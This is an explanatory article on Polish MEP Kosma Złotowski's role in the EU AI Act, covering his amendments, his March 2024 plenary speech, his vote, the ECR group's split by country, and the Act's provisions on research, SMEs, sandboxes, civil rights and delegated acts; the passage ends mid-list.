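# Kosma Złotowski on the final EU AI Act: his March 2024 speech and vote

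## What was Parliament deciding in March 2024, and what was Złotowski's part in it?

Kosma Złotowski is a Polish member of the European Parliament (MEP) for Law and Justice, a national-conservative party in Parliament's European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) group. He followed the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) for the ECR in the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO). On 12 March 2024 he gave the group's speech in the final debate on the law, and the next day he voted for it. He is still an MEP, and the European Parliament's *Kosma Złotowski* page lists him as a member of the transport committee, a substitute in IMCO and a Quaestor, one of the MEPs who look after members' administrative affairs.

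The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts such laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, must then both approve the same text. By March 2024, negotiators for Parliament and the Council had agreed on a text, and Parliament had to decide whether to accept it.

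### What a shadow rapporteur does

Two MEPs were the bill's rapporteurs, which meant they drafted Parliament's position and led its negotiators. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, was rapporteur for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the civil liberties committee (LIBE). The other political groups followed the work through shadow rapporteurs.

Under Rule 215 of the European Parliament's Rules of Procedure (2023), a shadow rapporteur follows a report on behalf of a political group and looks for compromises in committee. Rule 74 adds a seat on the team that negotiates with the Council, if the group wants one. The team receives the documents for each meeting at least 48 hours ahead, or 24 in urgent cases. Neither rule lets a shadow block a deal or obliges the rest of the group to vote as the shadow does.

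Because two committees shared the bill, the ECR had two shadow rapporteurs. The ECR Group's *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics*, a press release on the committee vote of May 2023, names them as Złotowski in IMCO and Rob Rooken, a Dutch MEP, in LIBE. Parltrack, a website that collects Parliament's data, lists Złotowski's amendments in *272 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, the bill's procedure number. Its *Activities of Rob ROOKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists only 27, which also differ in kind, as most of them are about fundamental rights. Rooken wanted to delete every exception that would let police identify people by their faces in public places, to ban emotion recognition, and to make users of high-risk systems publish an assessment of the effect on people's rights.

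By contrast, one of Złotowski's amendments would have narrowed the Commission's statement that remote biometric identification systems should be subject to human oversight. He proposed that this apply only when appropriate, and where oversight had a proven added value for health, safety and fundamental rights. The amendment was to a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, and is not enough to show his general views on surveillance. But it does suggest that the ECR had no single position on the subject, which later gave the negotiators the most trouble.

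### How the Act works

The Commission based its proposal on how an AI system is used and how risky that use is. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a summary of the bill's progress by the European Parliament's research service, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

At the top are uses that the law forbids. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the deal of December 2023, lists six:

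- sorting people by their biometric data into sensitive categories such as religion, race or sexual orientation
- collecting facial images in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics
- manipulating people in ways that get round their free will
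- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation

Most of the Act's duties apply to the next level, high-risk systems, which could do significant harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example in medicine, the courts or the workplace. Their makers must show that the data are of good quality, that the system is secure and that a human can control it. Parliament also secured a mandatory assessment of the systems' effect on fundamental rights, which extends to insurance and banking. People can complain about AI systems, and can ask for an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that affects their rights.

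Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements. For example, publishers must label deepfake audio and video, as well as AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, said Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, in the plenary debate (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2024). Other systems face no new obligations. Susana Solís Pérez, who had drafted the environment committee's opinion on the bill, said low-risk systems made up 80% of all uses.

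General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit badly into this scheme because they have no single use to classify. The Act therefore regulates the models themselves, in two tiers. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the Commission, keep the models secure and report on energy efficiency. Until harmonised European standards exist, these providers can rely on codes of practice to show that they comply.

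The December deal set fines ranging from €7.5 million or 1.5% of a company's worldwide turnover to €35 million or 7%, depending on the breach and the size of the company. It also provided for regulatory sandboxes, where firms can develop and test a system under supervision before they sell it.

### From the proposal to the deal

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021, as Radel-Cormann (2024) recounts in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. The Council agreed on its position on 6 December 2022. Its text narrowed the definition of AI, excluded national security, defence and military uses from the law, and changed the provisions on police. It also exempted systems in sensitive fields from the high-risk category if they were unlikely to cause serious harm.

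Parliament took longer, and Tudorache later thanked the shadow rapporteurs for their work on more than 3,000 amendments. The IMCO and LIBE committees approved the amended text in a joint vote on 11 May 2023, by 83 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) show that the five ECR members were already divided. Złotowski, Rooken and Jadwiga Wiśniewska voted for the text, Eugen Jurzyca voted against it and Vincenzo Sofo abstained.

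On 14 June 2023 the full Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Like the Council, Parliament wanted to narrow the high-risk category. Under its version, a system would have to pose a "significant risk" to be included. MEPs also exempted most research and most free and open-source components. Both institutions had moved towards lighter duties for industry before they began negotiating with each other, and the hard bargaining was over other issues.

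That bargaining took place in trilogues, closed meetings of Parliament, Council and Commission. The last one began on 6 December 2023 and ended shortly before midnight on 8 December. It lasted 36 hours according to Eunews (2024), but Breton told MEPs it lasted 38 and was the longest trilogue in the history of the EU institutions. It produced a provisional agreement, which Parliament and the Council still had to approve. All 27 member states approved it in February 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that the IMCO and LIBE committees followed on 13 February, by 71 votes to 8 with 7 abstentions.

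### What Parliament gave up, and what it kept

The table compares Parliament's mandate with the deal.

| Issue | Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public places | Full ban | Police may use it for listed purposes, under conditions |
| Biometric identification from recordings | Ban, except for severe crime and with a judge's prior approval | Police may use it to search for a person convicted or suspected of a serious crime |
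| Emotion recognition | On the list of bans | Ban at work and in education |
| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban on predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime |
| Bulk collection of facial images | Ban | Ban |
| General-purpose models | Duties to protect health, safety and rights for all providers of foundation models | Transparency for all; duties to assess and reduce risk for the most powerful only |

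The largest concession was on live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people in a public place with a database in real time. The Act calls it real-time remote biometric identification. In 2021 the Commission proposed banning police from using it except to find victims, prevent an imminent threat or track down suspects of serious crime. Parliament removed the exceptions, and the Council wanted them back. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) lists police and national security exceptions, especially for live facial recognition, as one of two issues that had stalled the talks in the preceding month.

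The exceptions returned on the last day, so police may use live identification to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific terrorist threat, and to find people suspected of crimes on a fixed list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery. Each use needs limits of time and place and prior approval from a court or another independent authority. The SHARE Foundation's *EU proposal of the AI regulation adopted* explains that in an emergency the police can start first and obtain the approval within 24 hours. Agence Europe thought that the Council had the advantage that day, and the earlier texts support this view, since the final rule is much closer to the Commission's proposal than to Parliament's mandate. Svenja Hahn, who spoke for the liberal Renew group in March, said that MEPs had been unable to get a ban past the member states but had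 created important legal obstacles to surveillance.

After the June 2023 vote, Rooken said in the ECR Group's *Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations* that the EU should not allow facial recognition in public spaces. His position lost along with Parliament's. Złotowski's public statements that year focused on innovation, sandboxes and help for small firms, where the deal gave him much more of what he had asked for.

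Parliament did better on general-purpose models. Breton told the European Parliament that the binding rules for them were an initiative of its rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs. This slightly overstates Parliament's role, since the Council's 2022 text already had provisions on general-purpose systems, but the duties on the underlying foundation models do go back to Parliament's mandate. To get those duties, Parliament accepted a narrower scope. Kim Van Sparrentak, speaking for the Greens, would have liked mandatory testing for all large language models and image generators, but the deal requires it only for the largest.

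It is hard to establish how much of this any one shadow rapporteur brought about, because trilogues are held in private and Breton thanked the shadow rapporteurs collectively. Złotowski was entitled to a place on Parliament's team through his political group, and his amendments show some of what he wanted from the bill, but neither fact proves that a particular clause is his work.

### Why the March vote was a yes or no

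Parliament's rules favour a deal that negotiators have already made. The committees responsible vote on it as a whole, as IMCO and LIBE did in February. Rule 59 applies in plenary. In the edition published by the European Parliament (2021), MEPs vote on a provisional agreement first, in a single vote. A political group or a twentieth of MEPs can ask Parliament to vote on amendments instead, but a majority must agree. If the agreement fails in the single vote, the President sets a new deadline for amendments and MEPs return to the bill at a later sitting.

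MEPs could therefore legally reopen the text, but any change to its substance would have sent Parliament back to the 27 governments, which had approved one particular wording. European elections were due in June. Negotiators had spent most of the last day of the longest trilogue on record on the police exceptions, and an MEP who voted no in the hope of tightening them risked getting a later law, a weaker one or none.

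An MEP who disliked one part of the package had to weigh it against the rest. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech MEP who spoke for the Left group in the debate on 12 March, rejected the entire text because it permits biometric surveillance. Van Sparrentak also wanted stronger bans but still called the vote a revolutionary step. A vote in favour, including Złotowski's, is therefore weak evidence of support for any single provision.

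Parliament approved the agreement on 13 March by a large majority. Before the Act could become law, lawyers and linguists still had to check its wording and the Council had to formally endorse it.

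## What did Złotowski say about the final deal?

Złotowski's main statement on the final text is the speech he gave in Polish for the ECR on 12 March 2024, which is eight sentences long after the greeting. There is no known statement by Złotowski or the ECR Group on the deal of December 2023, or by Złotowski on the day of the vote. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) Group was quicker to claim credit. Shortly before midnight on 8 December, it said in *New EU rules for Artificial intelligence allow for innovation and regulate risks* (2023) that it had fought for room to innovate.

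### The speech of 12 March 2024

According to the European Parliament's record of the debate, Złotowski began by telling MEPs that AI was changing our reality, that its capabilities kept growing and that people could use it successfully in more and more areas. He said this also brought a risk that "we cannot ignore". Europe therefore needed, he argued, clear criteria for assessing the safety of products and services that use AI and a list of banned uses, especially where public institutions use the technology.

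The Act contains both, although its bans go well beyond public institutions. For example, the final text bans social scoring by companies as well as public authorities, while the Commission's 2021 proposal banned it only for public authorities.

Złotowski then said that the law took account of the ECR's priorities, and named four:

- an exemption for the research and development phase
- fewer requirements and burdens for small and medium-sized firms
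- a stronger role for regulatory sandboxes
- real guarantees for the protection of civil rights and privacy

Złotowski used an impersonal Polish phrase, *udało się uwzględnić*, which means roughly "it proved possible to include". He said that the text contained things the ECR wanted, without claiming that the ECR had put them there.

The last three sentences of Złotowski's speech were about the future. He said that whether the rules work now depends on the competence and commitment of the member states and the bodies that will implement them. He added that Europe cannot only regulate but must also educate, invest and innovate, and he hoped that the AI Act would not get in the way of this. It was a cool ending for an MEP who was about to vote in favour, but Hahn, speaking for Renew, also said that the law must not become a brake on innovation.

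Złotowski did not mention general-purpose models, although the final Act differs sharply from what he once proposed for them. In June 2022 he tabled an amendment, listed on Parltrack, that would have left general-purpose AI systems outside the law until someone put them to a regulated use, and then placed the duties on whoever did so. The final Act places duties on the makers of the models. He may well have changed his mind, since he wrote the amendment before ChatGPT's release and later voted in committee for a text that regulated foundation models.

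### What had changed since 2023

Złotowski had commented on the bill three times in the spring of 2023. On 11 May, after the committee vote, he welcomed the sandboxes and the help for small firms. He also said in the ECR Group's press release that public authorities must take the utmost care to ensure that people can understand decisions made with AI. He expected the law to need review and updates as the technology developed. He was optimistic about the economy, and argued that a shorter working week would require higher productivity, which AI tools could provide.

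On 13 June he spoke for the ECR in plenary. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) records him comparing AI to a medicine, which has side effects but can do far more good than harm. He said the ECR's most important aim was to balance the new administrative duties for companies, especially small and medium-sized European technology firms, against the protection of consumers and citizens. The next day, in a statement from the ECR Group, he called Parliament's mandate "a good starting point for further amendments", above all in areas that matter for innovation.

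In its June 2023 statement, the ECR called for incentives for research, support for small technology firms, stronger sandboxes and transparency in high-risk areas. Złotowski's list in March 2024 has the same first three items, but in place of transparency it has civil rights and privacy, which is a much broader claim and the hardest of the four to defend.

The tone of Złotowski's remarks changed more than their content. In June 2023 he said that Europe needed the rules as soon as possible to control and understand AI. Nine months later he hoped that the same rules would not be an obstacle. His call for a list of banned uses and his emphasis on the authorities that would apply the law were also new. He no longer asked for amendments or a later review, perhaps because the negotiations were over.

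### Research and development

The final Act has two general exemptions for research, which the Commission's proposal lacked. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The second exemption is closer to what Złotowski called the research and development phase, and it is more useful to companies because it covers products they intend to sell.

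An imaginary Polish software company with eight employees and a turnover of €1 million is writing a program to rank job applicants. Article 2(8) exempts it from the AI Act while it trains the program on old applications in its own office. Data protection law still applies, because the applications contain personal data. The exemption ends if the company tests the program in real-world conditions, on people who are actually looking for a job, or when it puts the program on the market. The company must then meet all the duties for high-risk systems, because recruitment is a high-risk use.

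Złotowski can show that he asked for this early. In March 2022 he proposed two research exemptions in the legal affairs committee, among the changes in the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022). According to Parltrack, the first covered systems that people develop and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and Article 2(6) now has the same phrase. The second protected research and development as long as it did not lead to a system going on the market or into service. He tabled both again in the transport committee in May, and slightly different versions in IMCO and LIBE in June. (This repetition is also one reason why his total of 272 amendments is so high.)

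However, the Council's position of December 2022 has the same phrase, and the rule on real-world testing comes from Parliament's mandate, so the final wording could have come about in several ways. Złotowski said only that an exemption for research was an ECR priority. The amendments prove that, but not that the ECR obtained the exemption.

### Small firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) get four main kinds of relief in the Act.

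Article 11 lets small and medium-sized companies submit the technical documentation for a high-risk system on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. Article 62 gives them priority access to sandboxes, along with training, advice and lower fees for conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 63, microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million, can meet parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way.

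Under Article 99, the maximum fine for most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to SMEs. The company with the recruitment program could therefore pay at most €30,000, which is 3% of its turnover.

So the burdens are lighter, but Złotowski's phrase "fewer requirements" goes too far. Under Article 63, microenterprises must still meet the other requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A company with eight employees has less paperwork than a multinational and pays less if it breaks the rules, but its program has to meet the same standards. In 2026 the EU extended the relief for SMEs to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, according to Lynx Legal's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

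The ECR's role is harder to show for small providers than for research. Article 55 of the Commission's proposal already offered small providers lower fees, advice and priority access to sandboxes. Parltrack lists no amendment by Złotowski to that article. The Council's 2022 position already lowered the maximum fines for SMEs and exempted microenterprises from the rules on quality management.

Złotowski proposed lighter rules for companies of every size. In the legal affairs committee, he proposed halving all the maximum fines, which would have cut the highest from €30 million or 6% of turnover to €15 million or 3%. He did not repeat this proposal in the IMCO and LIBE committees, and the final Act raised the highest fine.

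Another of his amendments would have had a much larger effect. It would have removed a system from the high-risk category if it only produced a recommendation that a human had to turn into a decision. The recruitment program would probably have been exempt, since it ranks applicants and leaves the choice to the employer. The final Act has a narrower exception in Article 6(3), for systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people, as this program does, always remain high-risk.

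### Regulatory sandboxes

The claim about sandboxes is well supported. The Commission's proposal described how sandboxes should work but let member states decide whether to set them up. Article 57 of the final Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI Measures in Support of Innovation*, requires each member state to establish at least one. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, and Lynx Legal reports that the EU has since moved it to 2 August 2027. In July 2026, Poland's president signed a law to create a sandbox, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland to launch AI testing 'sandbox'* (2026).

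For the company with the recruitment program, a sandbox would work roughly as follows:

1. The company applies to the national authority, which has three months to decide. As an SME it has priority if it meets the conditions, and under Article 58 it pays nothing, apart from any exceptional costs.
2. The company and the authority agree on a plan that sets out the aims, methods and duration of the tests. They can include tests on real applicants, with safeguards.
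3. The company tests the program under supervision. Suppose it finds that the program gives lower scores to women who have taken a career break. The authority advises on what the Act requires, and the company changes its training data. If there were a serious risk that the company could not reduce, the authority could stop the tests.
4. At the end the company receives a report on what it did and learned. It can use this as evidence when it shows that the program complies with the Act, and the supervisory authorities must take the report into account favourably.

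The company cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act as long as it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. It remains liable for damage, so an applicant harmed by the tests can still sue. Even with the final report, the company must carry out the conformity assessment before it can sell the system, although it should find this easier.

Article 59 lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for certain projects of substantial public interest, in areas such as health, the environment, energy, transport and public services. They have to keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete them afterwards. Recruitment is not on the list, so the company in the example would need another legal basis for using old applications.

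Whether firms will want to take part is less certain. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three problems for member states: building enough capacity, coordinating with each other and making the sandboxes attractive to providers.

Parliament won the obligation to set up sandboxes, which the Council's position had left optional, but it is hard to credit the ECR in particular. Złotowski tabled amendments to two paragraphs on sandboxes, one on their purpose and one on the reports that authorities must submit, but these did not require member states to create sandboxes. Other groups wanted sandboxes just as much. Eva Maydell, an EPP member, sought to strengthen them in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022). Her colleague Axel Voss argued in committee that they would provide the data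 needed to train AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments to protect fundamental rights*. Tudorache and Hahn also praised them in the June 2023 plenary debate.

### Civil rights and privacy

Złotowski's fourth claim, that the Act contains "real guarantees", covers several rules of different strength.

The right to an explanation best fits what he had said in 2023. Under Article 86, people have this right only if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant could ask the employer what role the ranking program played and what the main elements of the decision were.

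Złotowski had proposed a stronger right to an explanation. Parltrack lists an amendment under which the explanation would have come automatically with the decision, together with the personal data behind it and information on how to complain. The ECR can therefore show that it wanted this right, but so did Van Sparrentak, Benifei and the liberal MEP Karen Melchior, who all presented it as an achievement in June 2023. Złotowski's amendment on recommendations would also have weakened the right. Both his version and the final one apply only to high-risk systems, so with that amendment the rejected applicant would probably have had no right to an explanation.

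Article 27 requires an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess the recruitment program before using it, but an ordinary private employer would not. Złotowski proposed only that users "may" carry out such an assessment, so the law is stricter than his amendment on this point. Credit for the obligation belongs to those who wanted it, including his ECR colleague Rooken.

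Złotowski demanded more of public authorities and wanted them to register each use of an AI system in an EU database. The Act includes a similar duty for high-risk systems, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

The Act mostly leaves existing privacy law in place. The European Parliament and Council's *Akt w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), the Polish text of the Act, states in recital 10 that people keep all their rights under EU data protection law, including those on fully automated decisions. Złotowski had asked for a similar recital in 2022. It is a useful clarification of protection that people already had.

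The bans in Article 5 are the strongest guarantees, and the police exceptions are the main reason to doubt that the guarantees are "real". Critics had attacked these exceptions for months. The European Civic Forum's *After the trilogues, the EU AI Act falls short of needed guarantees* (2023) pointed to exceptions for law enforcement, migration and national security. In the March debate, Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan independent, said the exceptions opened the door to authoritarianism, and Cornelia Ernst of the Left said they hollowed out the ban on live facial recognition. Defenders of the deal could point to the conditions on police use and to each member state's right not to allow live identification at all.

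Złotowski had wanted tighter limits. His 2022 amendments asked for less than the complete ban on live identification that Rooken proposed, and they added searching for missing persons, especially children and people with conditions that affect their memory, to the permitted uses. The final Act allows such searches. But he also proposed, in both the legal affairs committee and the lead committees, deleting the exception that lets police use the technology to find suspects. The final Act keeps that exception, with a shorter list of crimes than the Commission had proposed. Złotowski did not mention the exception in his speech.

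## How did Złotowski and the ECR vote, and why does the split matter?

Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Złotowski voted in favour, but his group split. The European Parliament's roll call lists 38 ECR members in favour, 8 against and 13 abstaining.

The table gives European Parliament figures for each group and leaves out the 87 MEPs who did not vote.

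| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats | 129 | 0 | 1 | 99% |
| European People's Party | 153 | 1 | 4 | 97% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 | 91% |
| Renew Europe | 80 | 2 | 7 | 90% |
| Identity and Democracy | 41 | 1 | 11 | 77% |
| **ECR** | **38** | **8** | **13** | **64%** |
| Members outside any group | 20 | 7 | 9 | 56% |
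| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 14% |
| **Whole Parliament** | **523** | **46** | **49** | **85%** |

The Left was the only political group that gave the Act less support than the ECR did. Even Identity and Democracy (ID), a nationalist group to the right of the ECR, was more favourable. But most of the Left's members opposed the law, whereas the ECR's members split between voting for it, voting against it and abstaining. ECR members made up less than a tenth of those voting but more than a quarter of those abstaining.

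The Act would have passed easily without any of the ECR's votes, so an MEP with doubts could abstain without putting the law at risk. Later changes to the Act were more divisive. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports 423 votes for the amending package of June 2026, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

### The split by country

The roll call lists members by group and not by country. Sorted by nationality, the ECR's votes look like this:

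| ECR members from | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Bulgaria | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Finland, Germany and Greece (one each) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Croatia, Romania and Slovakia (one each) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Czechia | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Belgium | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ECR's majority for the Act came largely from its Polish members. Only 16 of the group's 36 other members voted in favour. Among the 28 who were neither Polish nor Italian, 8 voted for, 8 voted against and 12 abstained.

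The day before the vote, Złotowski said on behalf of the whole group that the law took account of the ECR's priorities. More than a third of the ECR members who voted then declined to support it. Their votes do not prove him wrong, because a law can contain what a group asked for and still put off some of its members for other reasons. But only a majority of the group backed the AI Act, and his speech is better evidence of what Law and Justice thought than of a view that the whole group shared.

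Most of the larger delegations voted as blocs. The four Spaniards, all from the nationalist party Vox, abstained, as did the three Flemish members from Belgium. So did the four Czechs, although their party, the Civic Democrats, led a government that had approved the same deal in the Council a month earlier.

The ECR's Dutch and Swedish members were divided. Among the Dutch, Rob Rooken, Michiel Hoogeveen and Rob Roos voted against the Act, while Bert-Jan Ruissen and Dorien Rookmaker voted for it. Among the Swedes, Charlie Weimers and Johan Nissinen voted against it and Peter Lundgren voted for it.

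Rookmaker later corrected her vote to "against". Parliament publishes such corrections for information only, and they do not change the result. The official ECR figures therefore remain 38 for, 8 against and 13 abstentions, although 37, 9 and 13 better reflects how the members meant to vote. Counting the correction, Ruissen was the only Dutch member of the group to support the Act.

Patryk Jaki of the ECR was the only Polish MEP from any group to abstain. The other 43 Polish MEPs who voted all supported the Act, so Law and Justice voted the same way as its opponents at home.

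### The two shadow rapporteurs

The ECR's two shadow rapporteurs ended up on opposite sides. Złotowski voted for the final text and Rooken against it.

They had agreed the year before. The European Parliament's record of the committee vote of 11 May 2023 lists both among the supporters. After that vote, Rooken told the ECR Group that people were probably underestimating how much AI would affect their lives, and that Parliament had made an effort to protect fundamental rights.

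Złotowski was more specific in June 2023. He said in the ECR Group's statement that "mass surveillance of innocent citizens must be prevented", and he hoped the Council would share Parliament's concern about live facial recognition in public spaces. The negotiators then gave up the full ban on it.

Rooken may have voted no in March 2024 because the final text lacked the ban, as he had supported an earlier text that included it. However, he is not known to have explained his vote. Hoogeveen and Roos also voted no, so the three may instead have shared a wider objection to the law, or to EU legislation of this kind.

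Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens group, is a useful comparison because he did give his reasons. Like Rooken, he voted for the text in committee in 2023 and against it in March 2024. According to the European Parliament's record, he said in the plenary debate that the Act failed to protect people from a high-tech surveillance state and instead regulated in detail how to introduce one. He called for a vote against the Act, which he said made biometric mass surveillance possible.

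Others on the right saw the police exceptions as an advantage. Jean-Lin Lacapelle, who spoke for ID, was pleased that police could use AI to look for abducted people and investigate the risk of terrorist attacks. The ECR had no agreed view on the exceptions. Złotowski voted for the Act even though his own amendments had asked for narrower exceptions than it allows.

### The ECR's other speaker

Vincenzo Sofo, an Italian, was the only other ECR member who spoke in the debate. He abstained in committee in May 2023 and voted in favour in March 2024, moving in the opposite direction from Rooken.

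Sofo called the Act a first step towards bringing order and ethics to a sector in which, he said, large multinationals had so far defied fundamental rights. He praised the bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, which he thought essential to keeping a "Big Brother" surveillance society out of Europe.

Sofo spent the rest of his time on what he called the ideologisation of algorithms. His example was Google's image generator, which was in the news that month. He said Google had filled it with so many politically correct and "woke" algorithms that it would not even create portraits of white men. He concluded that AI is not neutral and can become a powerful weapon for manipulating people's minds and aligning them with a dominant ideology.

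Sofo's speech has little in common with Złotowski's. Złotowski mentioned banned uses and civil rights, but most of the priorities he listed were about helping researchers and companies. Sofo treated companies as the main threat and did not mention research, small firms or sandboxes. Two members of the same group could therefore vote for the Act for quite different reasons, Sofo because it restrained technology companies and Złotowski because it spared them some of the burden.

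Both ECR speakers voted in favour, so nobody used the group's time in the debate to explain why 21 of its members did not. The reasons for most of those 21 votes are unknown. They may have included the cost to business, the police exceptions or a general dislike of EU regulation, and members with these different objections would want very different changes to the law.

### Svenja Hahn, who had similar worries and abstained

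Hahn, a German liberal, is the closest match to Złotowski outside the ECR. She too spoke for her group and wanted a law that left room for innovation, but unlike him, she abstained.

Hahn told MEPs she was judging the Act by three demands she had made three and a half years earlier: that it promote innovation, strengthen civil rights and harmonise the single market. She found some successes. The definition of AI followed international usage, sandboxes were coming, and the law made clear who was responsible for what along the supply chain.

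But Hahn said that bureaucracy and unclear rules remained, and that big technology companies would cope with them more easily than small and medium-sized ones. Złotowski had presented the treatment of small firms as an achievement. Both were describing the same provisions, and Hahn's more cautious view fits them better.

They also differed on civil rights. Złotowski spoke of "real guarantees", while Hahn said she had fought for stronger rules on predictive policing and on identifying people from recordings. She thought Parliament had improved the Commission's proposal, but she would have liked stronger protection of civil rights and more enthusiasm for innovation.

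Five other German members of Renew and Yana Toom from Estonia abstained with Hahn, while 90% of the group's voting members supported the Act. Hahn had voted for Parliament's version in committee in May 2023, so her support had weakened during the negotiations. She did not say in the debate how she would vote, but her speech makes the abstention easy to understand.

Złotowski could also have abstained, which would have fitted the cool ending of his speech. His vote in favour suggests he thought the deal was worth having despite the risk, though it does not mean he had fewer doubts than Hahn.

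### Złotowski's earlier votes on the Act

Besides the final vote, one of Złotowski's votes on the Act is certain, the one in favour in committee on 11 May 2023.

His vote in plenary on 14 June 2023 is less clear. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023) records that Parliament approved the text, but not how each member voted. Złotowski probably voted in favour, since he welcomed the result the same day as a good starting point. The vote was also less of a commitment than the one in March 2024, because it approved only an opening position for negotiations with the Council. Immediately afterwards, Parliament agreed to Tudorache's request to send the bill back to the committees for those negotiations.

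The vote totals also don't show how individual members voted on 13 February 2024, when IMCO and LIBE approved the final deal. Agence Europe called the majority overwhelming, with eight members voting against and seven abstaining. Złotowski may well have voted for the Act at every stage, but that is an inference from two votes and a press statement.

### The Media Freedom Act

Złotowski did not support every agreement that came out of a trilogue, so habit does not explain his vote on the AI Act. In the roll call immediately before that vote, he opposed the provisional agreement on the European Media Freedom Act, a law meant to protect journalists and the media from political interference. Parliament approved that agreement by 464 votes to 92, with 65 abstentions.

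MEPs first voted 535 to 56, with 18 abstentions, against opening that agreement to amendments. Rooken was one of six ECR members who wanted to vote on amendments. Złotowski opposed reopening the agreement and then voted against it. The day's roll calls include no request to open the AI Act to amendments.

The same 59 ECR members took part in the votes on the two laws, so it is possible to compare them directly:

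| ECR members | Media Freedom Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 23 Poles | All against | 22 for, 1 abstained |
| 8 Italians | All abstained | All for |
| 4 Spaniards | All against | All abstained |
| 3 Belgians | All for | All abstained |
| Rooken, Hoogeveen and Roos | All against | All against |
| Whole group | 9 for, 34 against, 16 abstained | 38 for, 8 against, 13 abstained |

The ECR was even less united on media freedom than on AI, and both times it divided mainly by national delegation. The split over the AI Act was therefore not a sign of an unusual dispute about technology.

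It is also unclear how far Złotowski's vote was a personal judgement, because he voted with nearly all his Polish colleagues both times. As the delegation's specialist on the bill, he may have persuaded them to support it, or he may have followed a position the party had already settled. Jaki joined the other Poles against the Media Freedom Act but abstained on the AI Act minutes later, so a Polish member could at least depart from the majority by abstaining.

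## What did he say about putting the Act into practice, then and since?

In his one sentence on implementation in March 2024, Złotowski said the Act's success depended on the competence and commitment of the member states and the bodies that apply it. Those bodies could include the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, but he did not mention it. He also did not mention delegated acts, which let the Commission change parts of the Act. The office and delegated acts give the Commission a large part in implementation, so the Act's success did not depend on national governments alone.

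### What the Commission can change

Delegated acts can change or supplement only non-essential parts of a law, and Parliament or the Council can block them. The AI Act, as MEPs approved it in 2024, allows such acts under eight of its articles. Three of these matter most for deciding who has to comply:

- Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the list of high-risk systems, change them or remove them.
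- Article 6 lets it change the exceptions for systems that are on the list but pose no significant risk.
- Article 51 lets it change the threshold above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk". The Act set this at 10²⁵ calculations during training.

The other five mostly concern documentation and conformity checks. The Commission cannot use a delegated act to ban anything, because that would require a new law.

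The high-risk list shows how the procedure works. It already covers systems that price life and health insurance. Suppose the Commission wanted to add home insurance:

1. The Commission checks that the use belongs to one of the eight areas on the list, which include employment, education and essential services. Home insurance might count as an essential service. A use outside all eight areas would need new legislation.
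2. It must find that the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as the risk from systems already on the list. Among other things, it considers how many people the system affects, how much they depend on the result and how easily someone can reverse it.
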